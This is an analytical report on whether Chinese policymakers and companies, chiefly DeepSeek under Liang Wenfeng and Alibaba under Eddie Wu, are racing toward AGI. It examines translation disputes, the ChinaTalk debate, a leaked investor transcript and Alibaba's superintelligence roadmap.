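Much also depends on translation, and CSET's own staff disagree about it. Hannas and his co-author Huey-Meei Chang told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that Chinese writers use tongyong rengong zhineng and "AGI" interchangeably, often with the English letters in brackets after the Chinese. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they said. Yet the CSET translator of Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* chose "general purpose" because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. Where a text includes the English letters, they help show which meaning is intended. Readers have to judge the other texts one by one, because Hannas's general rule would lead them to misread some ordinary industrial policy as a search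 for AGI.

Even if he is right about the goal, he describes an effort slower than a sprint. He and his colleagues think China's advantage may be that it can back longer-term strategies than American companies can. A state could fund such work for decades without expecting AGI soon.

### ChinaTalk's Believer and Skeptic

The other reply to the specialists is that China isn't one actor, so founders can seek AGI while officials seek diffusion. ChinaTalk reached this view in early 2025 by staging a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic over whether Chinese policymakers, laboratories and investors are "AGI-pilled". An AGI-pilled actor expects AGI within years and would invest heavily on that basis, as ChinaTalk thinks OpenAI and Anthropic do.

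The Believer begins with the government's 2017 goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Skeptic replies that Beijing was then interested in facial recognition, surveillance and self-driving cars, and that its AI "megaproject" spent only US$300 million, on dozens of small research projects. For 2023, the Believer cites the Politburo's call for tongyong rengong zhineng. The Skeptic replies that the industry ministry afterwards put the subject in a funding round with the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces, for projects that aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips. The Skeptic's approach is sound, because what officials fund after a slogan is better evidence of what they meant than the slogan.

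The Believer's stronger example is Gao Wen, the head of Pengcheng Lab, who once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 Gao wrote in People's Daily that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition", a claim the Skeptic never really answers.

They then turn to DeepSeek. After its success, Liang Wenfeng met both Xi and Li Qiang, the premier. The Skeptic points out that hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's next work report featured AI Plus and AI-enabled phones. A vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, had also said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer calls that diplomatic language, meant to keep Americans calm. That might be true of a speech that foreigners will read, but it explains the ministry's funding round less well, because Chinese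 applicants need to know what the ministry will pay for.

In the debate over the companies, the Believer quotes the heads of four start-ups, including Yan Junjie of MiniMax, who compared the road to AGI to the Long March. The Skeptic admits that some start-ups are ambitious, but notes that Chinese investors are reluctant to pay for AGI and that Robin Li of Baidu said nobody yet knew how to reach it. Some investors were already reconsidering. Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist who had called AGI advocates "delusional" a year earlier, said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe.

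The Believer says that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if export controls let them. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across small and often underused data centres. The Skeptic concludes that China is short of belief in AGI, not chips. That follows for the state, which could perhaps have gathered the chips and didn't, but not for start-ups like DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no power to take over provincial data centres.

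ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon and no central project to build it. It called China's AI ecosystem "a patchwork" of ambitious founders, practical policymakers and wavering investors.

### What has changed since early 2025

ChinaTalk warned that its debate was a snapshot of early 2025, and that one sign of change might be the government or major investors "radically centralizing resources while changing their tone". In the debate, the Skeptic could say that no major Chinese start-up had a valuation above US$3.3 billion, with DeepSeek as a special case. Investors now value Moonshot alone at around US$50 billion. But the government has not visibly gathered the country's computing power into one project, so the part of the verdict about the state has held up better than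 the part about money.

In a 2026 ChinaTalk essay, Zilan Qian writes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She sees a movement from below, in which scientists at state-backed laboratories present their work on AGI as a contribution to AI Plus. The state pays some of them to pursue a goal that its ministries rank well below diffusion. Views on AGI therefore differ within the state too, and a simple contrast between ambitious companies and practical officials leaves these scientists out.

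The companies' goal may also be closer to the government's than the word AGI suggests. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A government facing a shrinking workforce would want such systems too. Graylin and colleagues did find disagreements over other matters, such as state ownership. Central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but companies that hope to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

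The view that companies and the state want different things has its own weakness, because it can fit almost any evidence. Bold statements come from founders and cautious ones from officials, so neither counts against it. The view is easier to test when the two aims compete for scarce resources. If Beijing had to give a batch of good chips either to hospitals and factories or to a company's next training run, its choice would be much better evidence than another speech.

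### Where the three positions part

The disagreement begins with what the founders mean by "AGI". Those who see a race think they mean a machine that will soon match or surpass people. The specialists suspect that they often mean something vaguer or further off. Those who separate the companies from the state tend to take the founders at their word, but don't need to assume any particular date. Only the founders' own definitions and forecasts can settle this, and the answer may well differ between companies.

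A founder who means AGI in the strong sense may still not be racing to build it. The specialists cite the companies' focus on efficiency as evidence that they aren't racing, but a shortage of chips could also explain that focus. A company's choices after it gets more money or better chips are better evidence, because only then can they show what it prefers.

The specialists and those who distinguish the state from the companies largely agree about the state. The Wire China wrote that China's top leaders had yet to make AGI "a national priority or target", and Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise found no official national goal, although the idea had been gaining influence in policy. Johnson and Hannas disagree because they count support for general models and embodied AI as support for AGI. Whether that is justified depends on whether the officials who approve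 the money want a human-level machine or a better factory robot.

The positions also differ on whether the companies or the state can change the other's aims. If founders and scientists can persuade the leadership, the claim that China is racing could become true even if it is false today. If officials can steer the companies towards applications, the specialists may turn out to be right about the companies as well. Influence can run in both directions. Yao Xu of CGAIG, a think tank at Fudan University in Shanghai, says policymakers consult companies before they draft rules. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive, act and adapt in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi, as Qian recounts in ChinaTalk. The official message from that session was still to keep AI application-oriented. Less than a year later,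 the new five-year plan included a promise to explore paths to tongyong rengong zhineng, though nothing public shows that Zheng's briefing was the reason.

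## DeepSeek: AGI ahead of products and profit

Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public, and most of what outsiders know about his aims comes from two interviews and a leaked transcript. He gave the interviews in May 2023 and July 2024 to Waves (暗涌), a publication of the Chinese technology news company 36Kr. The transcript is of a closed online meeting with investors on 20 May 2026 and began to circulate that July. He named AGI as DeepSeek's goal each time, but he didn't lay out a full route to it, or explain why he thinks a company that wants AGI should hold back from making money, until the investor meeting.

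### The Waves interviews

The journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽) interviewed Liang both times. Her first piece, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), appeared the month his hedge fund, High-Flyer, named its new AI company. She asked whether he would train a general model or one for a field such as finance. "We're going to do AGI," he said. He thought language models were probably a necessary step, because human thinking might itself be weaving language in one's head. If so, human-like AGI could emerge from a language model. He called this a conjecture and said he wanted to test it out of curiosity.

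He told Yu that he probably could not find a commercial reason, because basic research earns so little for what it costs. The venture capitalists he had approached wanted a quick return, so he expected little money from them. When she said that High-Flyer's computing cluster burned money, he compared buying it to a family buying a piano because they can afford one and have people eager to play it.

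By the second interview, DeepSeek had released V2, a model so cheap to run that it set off a price war among Chinese developers. Yu asked Liang why he had redesigned the model's architecture when most Chinese companies copied that of Llama, Meta's open model. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang answered that copying is reasonable for a company that wants to release products quickly, but that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, which required getting stronger models out of limited resources. One result was a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, that needed only 5% to 13% of the memory of the usual design.

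He also said that for thirty years Chinese companies had left innovation to others and made money from applications, and that China should now contribute "instead of freeriding". He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. This national ambition bears on whether he sees America as the rival to beat, but he spoke of joining the work at the technical frontier. He said Silicon Valley was surprised to see a Chinese company join "their game" as a contributor.

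### How far to trust the 2026 transcript

DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial website, hosts a full text with a note that neither Liang nor the company has vouched for it. The business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) gave a stronger warning when it published its own copy, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), on 23 July. Its editors had not heard the recording, and they said the text came from speech recognition and AI editing and might contain errors in names, figures and wording.

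There is also evidence that the leak is genuine. On the same day, 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for National Business Daily that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek had confirmed the meeting and called the content genuine. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported the meeting's main message on 22 May, two days after the meeting and two months before the leak. A forger could have started from that report, but would have had little need to invent the dropped video connection and five-minute break that the leak mentions.

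Some of the errors change the meaning, though. In Huxiu's copy, Liang gives "not open-sourcing" as an example of a concession to others. Gelonghui's copy has "open-sourcing", and only that version makes sense. In Gelonghui's copy, he says that DeepSeek can't afford to "call" the largest models, where National Business Daily has "train".

The transcript probably contains an error in Liang's account of AGI. In the question session he appears to say that "general intelligence" should come after continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning from its work), because building it by hand would take too much data and labour. He had made almost the same complaint about embodied intelligence earlier in the meeting, so he probably meant that here too. The Low Down, a newsletter from the firm Momentum Works, translated the phrase as "general intelligence", which could easily lead English readers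 to conclude that Liang sees AGI as a separate project to start later. The transcript is more reliable for arguments he repeats than for any single phrase or figure.

### The route, step by step

Liang thinks a model can't replace an employee until it can pick up context for itself. He says current models already do better than people when given a clear problem, full instructions and all the context, but hardly anyone can supply all the context. A new employee spends two months getting to know a company, after which the boss can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over" and expect it to happen. With an AI system, the boss has to explain who Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him.

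He describes progress in AI as a staircase on which each step uses the ones below it. The staircase rests on the language model, and the further steps are these:

1. **Chain-of-thought reasoning**, which Liang calls the step of 2025. A model works through a problem in written stages before it answers, and so solves harder problems. He thinks this method has already passed the best people at competition mathematics and programming, and has stopped there, short of AGI.
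2. **Agents**, the step of 2026. An agent uses this reasoning to carry out a whole task. He expects agents to solve every problem within their reach and still not replace an employee.
3. **Continual learning.** The model goes on learning over a long period, as the new employee does. Liang says a model must have this ability to deserve the name of next generation.
4. **Models that build their successors.** A model that keeps learning could do everything people can do, he argues, including the research that produces the next version of itself.
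5. **Embodied intelligence.** AI enters the physical world, where it can do housework and look after the old.

He puts the steps in this order to save work. If DeepSeek began with robots, its staff would have to collect the data and solve the problems by hand, which he calls bitter labour. Building models that can do research first would let those models do most of the work on robots. He told the investors that nobody would need to work overtime with this approach.

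DeepSeek is already moving deliberately towards recursive self-improvement, though it is still far from it. Liang said the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help the company's developers, and only then to please users, because this was the fastest way to AGI. He added that the models still work alongside people and not on their own.

Continual learning is different from recursive improvement, though an investor at the meeting treated them as the same thing. Liang's route depends on getting from the first to the second. A model might learn a company's routines for years and never produce an idea for a better model. In Liang's favour, researchers learn much of their trade on the job, so a system that couldn't do so would probably make a poor researcher. Another investor asked whether taste and intuition, which matter a lot in choosing a research problem, would still matter once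 AI could improve itself. Liang answered that AI has plenty of both and cited its essays as proof, but a decent essay is weak evidence that a model could choose a good research problem.

The third step, continual learning, is also unsolved. Liang said that nobody, including DeepSeek, has found a method that works. He describes his researchers' search for one as a "lucky dip" that anyone can join and that takes ideas but hardly any chips. Mandatory projects are supposed to fill no more than half of an employee's time, leaving the rest for such exploration. Meanwhile, about half of the core researchers were labelling training data, because current models still depend on it. Judging DeepSeek's interest in AGI by its spending would therefore miss the research Liang considers most important, which costs very little.

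Liang is less clear about where on the staircase AGI arrives. At one point he calls the whole route AGI. Later he says that, leaving robots aside, he would define AGI by its ability to help produce the next version of the model. By that definition, AGI could come at the fourth step, and robots would be the last step in DeepSeek's plans but not a requirement for AGI. Both definitions are demanding, since even the fourth step covers everything people can do. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Liang therefore passes the first of the five tests, which asks whether an actor seeks AGI in the strong sense.

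### Why there is no video generator

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of intelligence, which he sees as running from language models to reasoning to agents. He said video generation is good business but has little to do with how intelligent a model can become. After OpenAI showed its video model, Sora, companies of every size rushed to build one, and he noted that the small ones later gave up. DeepSeek would build a video model only if it were a step toward AGI.

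He was more careful about world models, a loose term for systems that learn how an environment behaves and predict what will happen in it. He said they weren't important "at this stage" and conceded that people use the name for many different things. He regards search and the handling of images and sound as useful components of a product. They will eventually be necessary, since a model can't do some tasks without images, but they aren't needed to find out whether a training method works.

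In 2024 he had been much less sure. He said that DeepSeek was betting on mathematics and code, on multimodality (combining text with images, sound and the like) and on natural language, and that AGI might require contact with the real human world. He also said that his colleagues did not agree on a route. Within two years, one of the three bets had become a component. Zhu Songchun and other Chinese scientists who think intelligence has to develop in the physical world would say that he has the order backwards. Nobody can settle this yet, because nobody has reached the third step.

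### Restraint

Liang describes DeepSeek's commercial policy as restraint (克制), and he means it as a strategy for reaching AGI. He says AI might one day account for a tenth of the world's economic output, and that nobody can keep something that large to himself because other people will find ways to stop him. In his view, a company that wants to succeed therefore needs some way to limit its own gains.

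Liang explains the danger of greed with an example of companies undercutting each other. One company tries to take 5% of world output. A second does the work equally well, asks for only 1%, and wins the customers. A third accepts 0.1% and beats the second. This continues until a company takes too little to survive. Liang thinks OpenAI believed from the start that it could monopolise AI, and he expects it to face a series of challengers, first from America and then from China, where companies will accept less.

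This shows why a modest company might last, but he also claims that restraint makes AGI more likely. He gives his staff as one reason, calling the team's stability DeepSeek's only core interest and saying that people cheered in the internal chat group when the company cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been. DeepSeek also leaves many of its products unfinished so that its researchers have less to do and more time to think. He also wants as few enemies as possible, and said he would help even Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's published work if they got stuck.

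Liang's best example is from early 2025, when the R1 model brought DeepSeek a flood of users over the Chinese New Year. The company didn't try to make money from them or compete with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for more. At one point it would have been happy to stop maintaining the service, but the users wouldn't leave. Liang compared such opportunities to sesame seeds, and AGI to a watermelon further ahead. He calls both the chatbot and the sale of model access to businesses by-products of the work on AGI. This was also the main point of TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026).

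DeepSeek limits its profit but still charges well above cost. It sets its prices so that a batch of machines pays for itself in ten months, which Liang equates with a sixfold profit, a figure that fits a machine lasting five years. The figure also roughly agrees with DeepSeek's own analysis from February 2025, which put the profit margin on access to R1 at 545%, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. One investor wrote during the meeting that a ten-month payback was too profitable, and Liang agreed that he had room to cut prices. But he also said that customers would use about as much if he doubled the price. If so, DeepSeek gives up nearly half of the revenue it could earn.

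Openness and modest prices also support each other. When DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can sell access to it. Liang said that if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its cost, an outsider could offer the same model at twenty times cost and take the business. At DeepSeek's actual prices, outsiders can't make money because their running costs are higher. Publishing the weights therefore costs DeepSeek little while its prices stay modest, and gives it a reason to keep them that way.

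DeepSeek may do little because it is short of chips and salespeople, and Liang had a reason to present this as a virtue, since he was speaking to investors whose money he wanted. But he had said much the same in 2023, when he told Yu that he wanted even small apps to be able to use large models cheaply and did not want a few companies to monopolise the technology. In 2024 he had no plans to raise outside money, but in 2026 he told investors that new funding had greatly reduced the risk of losing staff, because employees now held valuable share options. He also said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its models, which would be enough to support a listed company.

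### When he expects AGI

When asked in 2024 how long AGI would take, Liang said "two, five, or ten years" and added that it would happen in our lifetimes. He gave no other range in these three conversations. When an investor asked him the same question in 2026, he talked instead about how soon Chinese models would match foreign ones. He then said that even matching them wouldn't be AGI, because a model would at least have to learn continually. He gave no date for AGI or continual learning.

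Continual learning and self-improving models may not follow at the same one-year intervals as reasoning in 2025 and agents in 2026. Liang was describing the first two steps after people had worked out how to achieve them, and the third, continual learning, may take one year or ten. He also told the investors that the moment to turn fully to commerce was still very distant, which suggests he doesn't expect to complete the remaining steps soon.

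So he only loosely passes the second test, whether an actor expects AGI within years. He thinks AGI may well be that close, but his plan doesn't depend on it. ChinaTalk remarked that he doesn't sound like he is in a hurry, and that his researchers apparently seldom work late. But he did want to turn the new money into chips quickly, ideally within six months. ChinaTalk also pointed out that a company that is behind has reason to hope the race is far from over.

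### Whether it matters to come first

Liang uses the word "singularity" for the stage at which models build their successors, but then retracts it and says he expects a gradual change that may last a long time. When an investor asked whether this meant the process had no critical point, Liang agreed that it had none, but said it would be non-linear because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

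If there is no critical point, there is no single day on which the winner takes everything, but acceleration could still favour the leader. If two laboratories follow the same accelerating path a year apart, the second reaches every level exactly a year after the first, but the gap between their levels keeps growing because the leader gains more each year than it did the year before. Whether the second can catch up depends on whether the first can use that gap to shut it out.

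Liang's argument about greed is meant to show that it can't, but the argument assumes that the cheaper rival is equally good. A company with a far better system could charge more and keep its customers. Liang is really relying on an older belief that leads in AI don't last. In 2023 he told Yu that no company could quickly build a technical advantage large enough to crush the others, because everyone worked from published papers and code. In 2024 he said that the moats created by closed models were temporary and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He acknowledged that catching up can be slow. Nvidia's chips hold no secrets in theory, he said, but they take so long to copy that the company still has a wide moat.

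That belief is least secure at the fourth step of Liang's staircase, because a company whose models did most of its research might publish nothing, leaving its rivals without models or papers to learn from. He told the investors that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably be open too, a remark that the state-owned outlet Yicai also reported, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. In 2024 he had said the company would not turn to closed models, so "probably" is a slight retreat. He hasn't said whether the newer remark covers a model that could do DeepSeek's research.

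Nothing else he told the investors suggests that he fears coming second. He said DeepSeek will certainly build AGI if the team stays together, and that other setbacks can only delay it by a year or so. He expects the age of AI to produce many companies worth trillions, including DeepSeek, and he thinks China alone will have room for three or four developers of large models. He does care about speed. When he listed the differences that will remain between developers, he put time second, after cost, and said that a few months could matter. But that is an ordinary commercial advantage, and the third test requires a loss that nobody can make up.

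Liang therefore seems to want AGI without believing that the winner takes all. His view is about companies competing in a market, and he did not discuss what a government or an army might do with a one-year lead. Someone who worries about that could accept everything he says about prices and still think that coming first is decisive. His view is also convenient for a company that is behind, and it would be easier to judge if DeepSeek took the lead and kept publishing its best models.

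### The dangers he did not mention

ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, and suggested that Liang may be less worried about the consequences of a race. The greatest risk he named was that his staff might leave. He discussed hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, as a product fault that better training could reduce. The omission is most striking at the fourth step, where he looks forward to models that develop their own successors but doesn't ask how people would keep control of them.

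This fits DeepSeek's earlier account of itself. When ChinaTalk translated the 2024 interview, it observed that the company's mission statement left out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity, and mentioned only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". The omission is relevant to racing as well as to safety, because fear of what a rival might do with AGI is one of the strongest reasons to want to build it first.

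Still, the investors didn't raise the dangers either, and a founder is unlikely to bring them up at a fundraising meeting. Others at DeepSeek have spoken publicly about them. In November 2025, Liang sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, in his place to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where the founders of Hangzhou's six best-known start-ups were due to share a stage. Chen said AGI had been the company's fundamental goal from the beginning and voiced concern about AI's impact, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025).

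## Alibaba: from AGI to superintelligence in 2025

Eddie Wu named AGI as Alibaba's goal on the company's quarterly call with investors on 20 February 2025. His prepared remarks covered AI spending without mentioning AGI. When a Citigroup analyst asked how much Alibaba would spend over the next three years and how that would affect its profits, Wu replied that the company's "first and foremost goal" in AI was to pursue AGI, and called this "our primary objective". The wording is an interpreter's, as transcribed in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, and Alibaba told listeners that the original language would prevail if the two differed.

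Wu gave a commercial reason for the goal. He said that today's uses of AI, such as search and writing, exist because researchers kept extending what models can do, and that extending it further would create more uses. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, by contrast, calls his company's products by-products of its work on AGI. Wu values AGI research partly for the products it makes possible, so he would lose much of his stated reason for pursuing it if it stopped producing anything to sell.

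### Four-fifths of human ability and half of world output

Wu defined AGI on the same call as AI that can "replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities". The interpreter began the sentence by citing unnamed studies, then broke off and started again, so it's unclear whether the figure came from those studies, though PYMNTS's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Spending in Pursuit of AGI* attributed it to them. It's also unclear from the definition how to count capabilities. A system that handled four-fifths of the tasks in an office might still leave the most important decisions to experienced staff.

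He argued that mental and physical labour accounts for about half of global GDP, so AGI could influence or even replace half of the world economy. But he defined AGI as able to do 80% of what people do, which suggests it could take over work worth only about 40% of GDP, if pay is spread evenly over everything people do. Some of that work is physical and would also need robots.

AI companies also wouldn't collect all the wages of the workers they replaced. If several of them offered equally good machine labour, competition would push its price down towards the cost of computing, and customers would keep most of the savings. Wu's argument explains why investors might accept heavy spending on AGI, but it doesn't show how much of the gain Alibaba could keep.

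In its written account of the call, Alibaba (2025) repeated the phrase "primary objective" and quoted Wu as saying that AGI would very likely make AI the world's largest industry. It left out the 80% definition and the argument based on wages. Alibaba gave no reason, but a company may well prefer to promote a new industry rather than talk about replacing wages.

Wu's statement went further than Alibaba's previous line. In November 2024, Alibaba (2024) had told investors only that the world was in the early stage of an AGI transformation. In a June 2025 letter to shareholders, Alibaba (2025) took a gentler tone than Wu had on the call, describing AGI as a long-term goal that participants around the world could reach together by building on its open models. This description hardly implies that Alibaba must reach AGI first. The letter adds the English letters "AGI" after tongyong rengong zhineng,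 which makes it less likely that the term merely means general-purpose AI there.

Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, described an aim close to Wu's in a rare appearance before staff in April 2025. Although he said the company was not trying to make machines "more like humans", he added that they should think like people and do things people can't, Fortune (2025) reported.

### Three stages to superintelligence

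On 24 September 2025, Wu told Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara conference in Hangzhou that AGI would be only a beginning and that AI would advance to ASI. The fullest English text of the speech, in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, describes AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" whose purpose is to free people from 80% of routine work. In February, the 80% had referred to all human capabilities. Routine work would be a much easier standard, so the September goal shouldn't be read as a second definition. Both the February definition and September's "human-like general cognitive abilities" describe something close to AGI in the strong sense, so Wu passes the first of the five tests.

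He divided the road to ASI into three stages, each named for what AI does in relation to people.

In the first stage, AI learns from humans. The internet had turned almost all human knowledge into digital text, and models trained on it learned to converse, answer questions and reason in several steps. Wu cited gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign that AI was nearing the best human performance across academic disciplines.

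In the second stage, AI assists humans. People set a goal, and an agent breaks it into steps and carries them out with software or physical devices. Wu said the world had reached this stage, though agents still mostly handled short, standard tasks. He thought longer tasks depended on coding, because an agent that can write and test programs can build the tools it needs. He called better coding a necessary step toward AGI, but he never said where in the three stages AGI would arrive.

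In Wu's third stage, AI surpasses humans. He said that AI must first have direct access to raw data from the real world and be able to learn by itself.

The condition about data comes from Wu's explanation of why AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and code. People created these subjects and recorded them in text, so a model can study the original material. In most other fields, it can study only what people have chosen to write down. Wu gave the example of a car company's chief executive planning next year's car from user surveys and internal brainstorming. An AI system given only the survey results has little information to use, but with all the underlying data from the vehicle, Wu said, it could design a far better car than people could through countless discussions.

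The example supports only part of his claim. Data from millions of cars could show which controls drivers never touch and which parts wear out early, much of which surveys miss, but it couldn't show directly what drivers would think of a car nobody has built. Wu compared the change to the one in self-driving systems, which moved from hand-written rules to learning from sensors. But a self-driving system can often get feedback on its steering within seconds, while a carmaker may wait years to learn whether a design succeeded.

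The other condition, self-learning, combines continual learning with recursive self-improvement. Wu expected every interaction to adjust the model. He also expected models to build their own training systems and upgrade their own architecture. He didn't explain how to achieve either, and continual learning was still unsolved when Liang spoke to investors eight months later.

Wu and Liang disagree about the order of the steps. Liang would leave the physical world until last, while Wu thinks AI must learn from it before it can surpass people. Wu's order suits Alibaba's business, because companies that connect their vehicles and factories to AI will need somewhere to store and process the data.

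Wu called the point when AI begins to improve itself a "singularity", after which technology would advance at a speed beyond imagination. He said Alibaba was optimistic about how people would live alongside a superior intelligence, and described agents and robots working around the clock in every home and factory. He did not explain how anyone would control a system that redesigns itself.

### "Inevitable" or "a certainty"

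How sure Wu sounds about AGI depends slightly on the translation. In Geopolitechs' text, AGI "now appears inevitable". *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, Afra Wang's (2025) essay on the conference, quotes him as saying that it "now appears to be a certainty", but the transcript at the end of the essay has "inevitable". Both versions keep the hedge "appears", and neither gives a date, so this sentence doesn't show that Wu expects AGI within years, which is the second test.

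The two transcripts differ more in what they leave out. Wang's condensed version omits the car example (which she retells in her essay), Wu's statement that the world is already in the second stage, and his forecast of how many cloud companies will survive. As a result, her version gives Wu's business plan less weight relative to his predictions about AI.

### What Alibaba would sell

That plan takes up much of the second half of the keynote. Wu predicted that large models would become the next operating system, the layer that connects users and software to computing power. People would describe what they wanted done in ordinary language, and the model would create an agent to do it.

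He wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of this system. Google lets phone makers use the basic Android software for free and earns money from the services around it. Alibaba similarly gives away many Qwen models and sells computing power. Wu had explained the logic in February, saying that the differences between companies' models were narrowing and that cloud computing was the clearest way to make money, because every model, open or closed, needs somewhere to run. But the comparison applies to only some Qwen models. In early 2025 Alibaba described its flagship model, Qwen2.5-Max, as proprietary.

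This operating system would run on a computer Wu called the "super AI cloud", a network of huge data centres. He said the world might have only five or six such clouds, a forecast that TechNode also reported. Alibaba was spending 380 billion yuan over three years to run one of them, and promised to spend more. The forecast is also a sales argument, because customers who believe it will want to sign up with a likely survivor.

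Some of Wu's predictions are in tension. He compared today's practice of sending requests to a remote model to using a terminal connected to one shared computer, as people once did. He expected models to run on all kinds of devices in future, yet he also said that the cloud would produce the vast majority of AI's output. He suggested that phones and data centres could share the work, but Alibaba rents out data centres and so has an obvious reason to expect them to do most of it.

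Most of this sales case would hold without superintelligence. Even agents that only ever did office work under human direction would need enormous amounts of computing, which Alibaba could sell. But the forecast of superintelligence helps Alibaba sell because it gives investors a reason to expect demand to keep growing for decades.

### A contest among cloud companies

In a market with five or six global platforms, coming second does little harm, though a company in seventh place may not survive. In February, Wu had ranked Alibaba as the world's fourth-largest cloud provider, which would put it among the survivors if the order held. This gives the company a strong reason to grow quickly, but it doesn't meet the third test, which is the belief that whoever comes second can't make up the loss.

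Wu's keynote does not mention the United States. Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, told reporters afterwards that competition was now "about systems versus systems", according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). He meant that a company's models, infrastructure and cloud depend on one another. On this evidence, Wu describes a commercial contest and fails the fourth test, which is whether an actor sees America as the rival to beat. He did not discuss how many of the five or six platforms would be Chinese, though governments might care a great deal about that.

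He also said little about what a lead in superintelligence would be worth. He treated the acceleration he expects from self-improving AI as good for humanity in general and didn't discuss who would own that AI.

### A "faith gap" and a change of mood

Wu's very expensive ambitions did not frighten shareholders. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9% during the day of the speech, to their highest level since October 2021, KrASIA reported. In February, the company's shares had risen by as much as 11% in New York after its results, according to Fortune (2025). Both events also brought news about Alibaba's ordinary business, so the rises can't show how much value investors placed on AGI or ASI.

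Industry observers were calmer. KrASIA noted that the roadmap wasn't entirely new and resembled a scale of AGI levels from Google DeepMind that ends with "superhuman". The technology research firm Forrester told its clients that ASI was "still too far away" and that AGI was "not close either". It nevertheless praised Alibaba's approach as practical and recommended that clients prepare their data and software for AI in the cloud.

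Wang had earlier described a "faith gap" in China, where people in technology constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it. Chief executives there preferred phrases such as "empowering thousands of industries" and rarely discussed machines that surpass people. Wang considered Wu's speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. The speech was more surprising because Wu was known for being reserved and seldom spoke in public.

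She also attributed the earlier lack of grand visions to the regulatory campaign that began in 2020, which left many founders afraid of saying the wrong thing in public. They retreated into technical jargon or silence until DeepSeek's success restored confidence. If executives said little about AGI because they didn't believe in it, their silence supports the specialists' case that they weren't racing, but if they were afraid, it is much weaker evidence of what they believed. Wang's essay supports both explanations but doesn't show how much each contributed.

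She also doubted that the vision matched what she had seen during five weeks in China that summer. An air conditioner sold as having DeepSeek's AI looked like any other. In Shanghai she visited a vast, partly empty development for AI companies, which a professor working there dismissed as "just real estate". These examples show that some companies use the AI label to satisfy officials and attract money, as the specialists would expect of a policy centred on diffusion. They are weak evidence about Alibaba, which was training its own large models.

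Wang said the speech borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley's optimism, and she compared Wu to a beginner acting the part of an American technology prophet. Wu may have been imitating others and still have believed what he said. Alibaba's statements after the excitement had passed are a better guide to whether the goal would last.

### Greater caution in Wuzhen

Six weeks later, on 7 November, Wu presented the same three stages at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reported that Wu now regarded AGI as "a present reality". The edited transcript below the report doesn't support this. In it, Wu says the second stage is the transition towards AGI, and that the world is "at its very beginning".

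He was also more cautious about ASI, which he said "remains far in the future". He gave no date for AGI or ASI. He may well expect AGI within years, but he hasn't publicly committed to that, so he passes the second test loosely at best.

At Wuzhen, Wu also linked his forecast to a national goal, which he had not done in his September keynote. He cited the government's AI Plus programme, which aims for China to enter a new stage of "smart" economic and social development by 2035, and said this was achievable at AI's current pace. A company can support AI Plus simply by selling AI to factories and hospitals, so Wu showed that Alibaba's ambition was compatible with the programme, but not that the government shared it.

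### Superintelligence in 2026

At the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu introduced a new measure of progress, the total volume of "machine thinking". He estimated it at less than 3% of all human thinking and expected it to reach more than 1,000 times the human total, an increase of at least 33,000-fold. He again compared AI to electricity. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the electricity the world generated in a year around 1900 would last only two hours today. The article points out that, by Wu's reckoning, the forecast is close to an estimate of how much the AI market can grow.

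The new measure counts the total amount of thinking machines do, regardless of its quality. A billion systems that each think as well as a junior clerk could together do far more thinking than humanity without any of them being superintelligent. Wu's forecast could therefore come true, and Alibaba could profit from it, even if no one ever built ASI.

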